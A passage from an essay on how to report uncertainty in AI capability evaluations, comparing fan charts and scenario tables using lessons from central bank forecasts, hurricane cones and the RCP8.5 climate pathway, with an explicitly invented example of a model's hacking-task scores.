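| Average error that people expected in their own forecasts | 0.30 points | 0.20 points | 0.33 points |

The band made people less likely to adopt the central bank's projection. They also forecast slightly less accurately than people who saw only the line, and disagreed more with each other about inflation two periods ahead. Rholes and Petersen conclude that showing uncertainty makes projections less effective.

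The paper's results look better for the band if the aim is to inform people about uncertainty. If everyone forecast rationally, the paper's equations imply typical errors of about 0.28 points for the next period and 0.32 for the one after. By that standard, people who saw the band had about the right level of confidence, and people who saw only the line were overconfident. The paper concludes that everyone was far too confident because it says a rational person would have expected errors of 1.13 points. But that figure is the size of the shocks to the simulated economy, and inflation moved by much less than the shocks did.

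The loss of influence that Rholes and Petersen found matters much less for capability reports than for central bank forecasts. A central bank wants people to share its forecast because their expectations affect inflation. An AI evaluator does not have this reason, because a model's hacking ability does not depend on what officials expect.

*Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), tested the fan chart against five other formats on 300 members of the public and 75 experts. About 80% of the public could find the most likely value in any of the formats, so the fan's bands did not hide the central forecast. Asked how likely inflation was to fall within a given range, about half of the public and four fifths of the experts answered correctly from a fan chart. When shown only a point forecast, more than three quarters of the public gave a specific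 probability, although the chart contained no information about it.

In a second experiment, participants updated their own forecasts after seeing the central bank's forecast and then watching it miss. Those shown a point forecast were initially 0.03 points closer to the best available forecast than those shown a fan chart. After a large, unexpected rise in inflation away from its longer-run path, those shown a fan chart were 0.25 points closer. The paper compares this trade-off to insurance. According to its conclusion, the benefit lasted after the bank issued a new forecast, but by then the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

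McMahon and colleagues did not test scenarios, so their study gives no reason to prefer fan charts over them. But it suggests that Bernanke's interviewees underestimated how well people can read a fan chart when they have to use it. Half of the participants from the public still got the probability wrong, even though they had a short explanation beside the chart and a financial incentive to answer correctly.

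People often misread the uncertainty shown on hurricane maps. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's expected track. It has traditionally based the cone's width on its own past forecast errors, so that the storm's center stays inside about two thirds of the time. Many people think the cone shows the area in danger, or that the storm will grow as the cone widens. Wind and flooding often extend well outside the cone.

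The line down the middle of the cone also misleads people. In 2004, forecasts for Hurricane Charley put the line near Tampa, but the storm came ashore farther south, near Punta Gorda, which was still inside the cone. The anthropologist Kenneth Broad and colleagues later described how people had concentrated on the line. Replacing the line with many possible tracks creates a different problem. The psychologist Lace Padilla and colleagues found that people judged a place to be in more danger when one of the sample tracks happened to cross it.

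### How a scenario became a forecast

Climate science has the best-known example of readers losing track of a scenario's conditions. RCP8.5 is one of four standard greenhouse gas pathways that researchers developed for climate models. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square meter, that the atmosphere would trap in 2100. RCP8.5 assumes rapid population growth, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal. Its developers placed it near the top of the range in earlier studies and did not give it a probability.

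Many papers and news stories called the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5 "business as usual", which sounds like a prediction of what will happen without new climate policies. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading. The pathway generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and policies already in place pointed to roughly 3°C of warming, not the pathway's nearly 5°C. Newspapers were wrong to present RCP8.5 results as the expected future, though a city might have been sensibly cautious to plan its sea defenses around them.

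Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended continued use of the pathway, pointing out that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within about 1% of it. They thought it remained useful for planning to the middle of the century. This defense is reasonable for some purposes. But because the scenario had no probability attached, both sides could cite real data and still disagree about what the scenario was for.

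### One AI result in three formats

The model from the earlier example attempted 50 hacking tasks five times each and succeeded in 30% of its runs. Suppose the developer must add stronger safeguards if the model can solve 50% of such tasks. All numbers in this example are invented.

A reader who sees only the point estimate, "30%, against a threshold of 50%", would probably conclude that the model is safely below the threshold.

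For the second format, the testers draw a fan chart of the score across token budgets. The score rises from 30% with 2.5 million tokens per run to 48% with 40 million. The bands below account for repeated runs on each task, using the same within-task correlation of 0.6 as before. To treat the bands as probabilities, the testers must assume they had no strong expectations before the test.

| Token budget | Central estimate | 50% band | 95% band | Chance that the true rate exceeds 50% |
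|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 30% | 26–34% | 20–40% | Well under 1% |
| 10 million | 39% | 35–43% | 28–50% | About 3% |
| 40 million | 48% | 44–52% | 37–59% | About 37% |

For the third format, the testers choose four scenarios and measure each with 250 runs on the same 50 tasks. Only the first scenario has the smaller budget.

| Scenario | Conditions | Score | 95% interval | Against the 50% threshold |
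|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Public version, safeguards on, 2.5 million tokens | 30% | 20–40% | Below |
| Large budget | Public version, safeguards on, 40 million tokens | 48% | 37–59% | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning access | Further training through the developer's service, 40 million tokens | 57% | 46–68% | Probably above |
| Published weights | Unrestricted training for hacking, 40 million tokens | 66% | 55–77% | Above |

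The fan is better for questions about the token budget. Each doubling of the budget adds about 4.5 points, so the central estimate would reach 50% at roughly 54 million tokens if the trend continued. A developer could use the fan to decide how many tokens to allow each customer. The scenario table has only two budgets, so a reader can't tell whether the score rose steadily between them or jumped.

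But the fan does not cover the case where the model's weights are published. At 40 million tokens, the top of the 95% band is 59%, while the score with published weights is 66%. A reader who took the top of the band as the highest score anyone could get from the model would make the same mistake as readers of the Bank's early chart.

The horizontal axis also differs, since the Bank's chart shows time and this one shows a token budget that someone chooses. The dates on the right of the Bank's chart will eventually arrive for every reader, but an attacker with enough money can use 40 million tokens immediately, so the right side of this fan is as current as the left.

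A separate scenario with a better scaffold would show the missing conditions more clearly than a skewed fan would, and the testers could then measure it. To skew the fan, they could keep the central value at 30% and use a spread of 5 points below it and 10 above, because better elicitation can only raise the estimate. The chance of exceeding 50% would rise from almost nothing to about 3%. But a reader couldn't tell whether the extra probability came from data or from someone's guess about better prompts, which was Bernanke's complaint about the Bank.

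The intervals for a large budget and for fine-tuning access overlap in the scenario table, but a task-by-task comparison could still show a clear improvement from fine-tuning. Readers might take the overlap to mean that fine-tuning makes no difference. A more skilled team might also train the published model to score well above 66%.

A fan chart shows the spread of outcomes under one condition, while a set of scenarios shows how much outcomes vary between conditions. Each row of the scenario table in effect gives the interval at one point on a separate fan chart. A report can use both formats by listing the four scenarios with their intervals and drawing the full fan chart for the one that matters most to the decision.

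### Whether the combination is too complicated

With the combined format, an official has to read four scores, four intervals and a chart instead of one number. Four kinds of access, five budgets and two scaffolds would produce 40 possible rows, and a report that printed them all would be as hard to use as Taylor's nine-path chart.

Most of those rows would not affect the decision. The testers can choose rows by asking who will be able to use the model after release and what those people could afford. If the developer offers no fine-tuning service, it can drop the fine-tuning row. An even number of rows also avoids Goodhart's problem, since no single row is in the middle. Changing one condition at a time, where possible, lets the reader see the effect of each. For example, only the budget changes between the first row and the second, so the budget explains the 18-point difference.

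The report still needs a headline, which can give each score with its condition: "With an ordinary account the model solved 30% of tasks, below the threshold of 50%. With published weights and further training it solved 66%." An official who reads only the headline will know that the result depends on access. A headline of "30%" would be simpler, but it would leave out the information that could change the official's decision.

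The experiment by McMahon and colleagues offers some support for this, because bands did not stop people from finding the central value. Officials also have staff who can study the details. But nobody appears to have tested a fan and a scenario table together, and readers who can understand either one alone might struggle with both. If a report on a capability test has room for only one, the scenario table with intervals is the safer choice, because it keeps some of the information about spread, while a fan for one kind of access leaves out the other kinds.

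The extra testing is a more serious drawback. Four scenarios at 250 runs each require 1,000 runs, and the last two also require training. A small evaluator may have the resources for only the first two, but it can still list the others as "not tested" so that readers don't assume the 30% covers them.

### Whether readers will pick the scenario they like

A developer who wants to release the model can quote the report's 30%, and a critic can quote its 66%. This objection is strong, because RCP8.5 shows that a label and a footnote are not enough to prevent selective quoting.

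Assigning a probability to a row makes little sense when the developer or an attacker chooses its condition. For example, the fourth row is certain to apply if the developer publishes the weights. If the developer keeps them private, the row matters only because someone might steal them.

Theft is different, because it is an event that nobody on the defending side chooses. Suppose the developer keeps the weights private and puts the chance of theft at 5% over the model's useful life. If attackers can otherwise afford the large budget, the chance that one of them has a model above the threshold is

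$$0.95 \times 0.37 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.40$$

The 1 is rounded up slightly, since a score of 66% with this interval leaves almost no chance that the true rate is below 50%. Averaging the two scores with the same weights would give 49%, which is not the score of any version an attacker could have, even though it looks like a pass.

The 5% is a judgment, much like the Bank's skew, but readers can see it and replace it. If a reader thinks theft has a 20% chance, the total rises to almost one half. The Bank's readers could not do this with a fan chart, because it combined the committee's probabilities into one shape without showing them separately.

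Even good probabilities won't stop people from quoting results selectively in public. The developer can at least limit its own freedom to do so by stating before the test which row it will compare with the threshold. For a model offered as a public service with private weights, that might be the large-budget row, with the theft calculation as a second check. For an open-weight release, it would have to be the last row. A developer could still choose a convenient rule, so a regulator would do better to tie the rule to the access the release will give.
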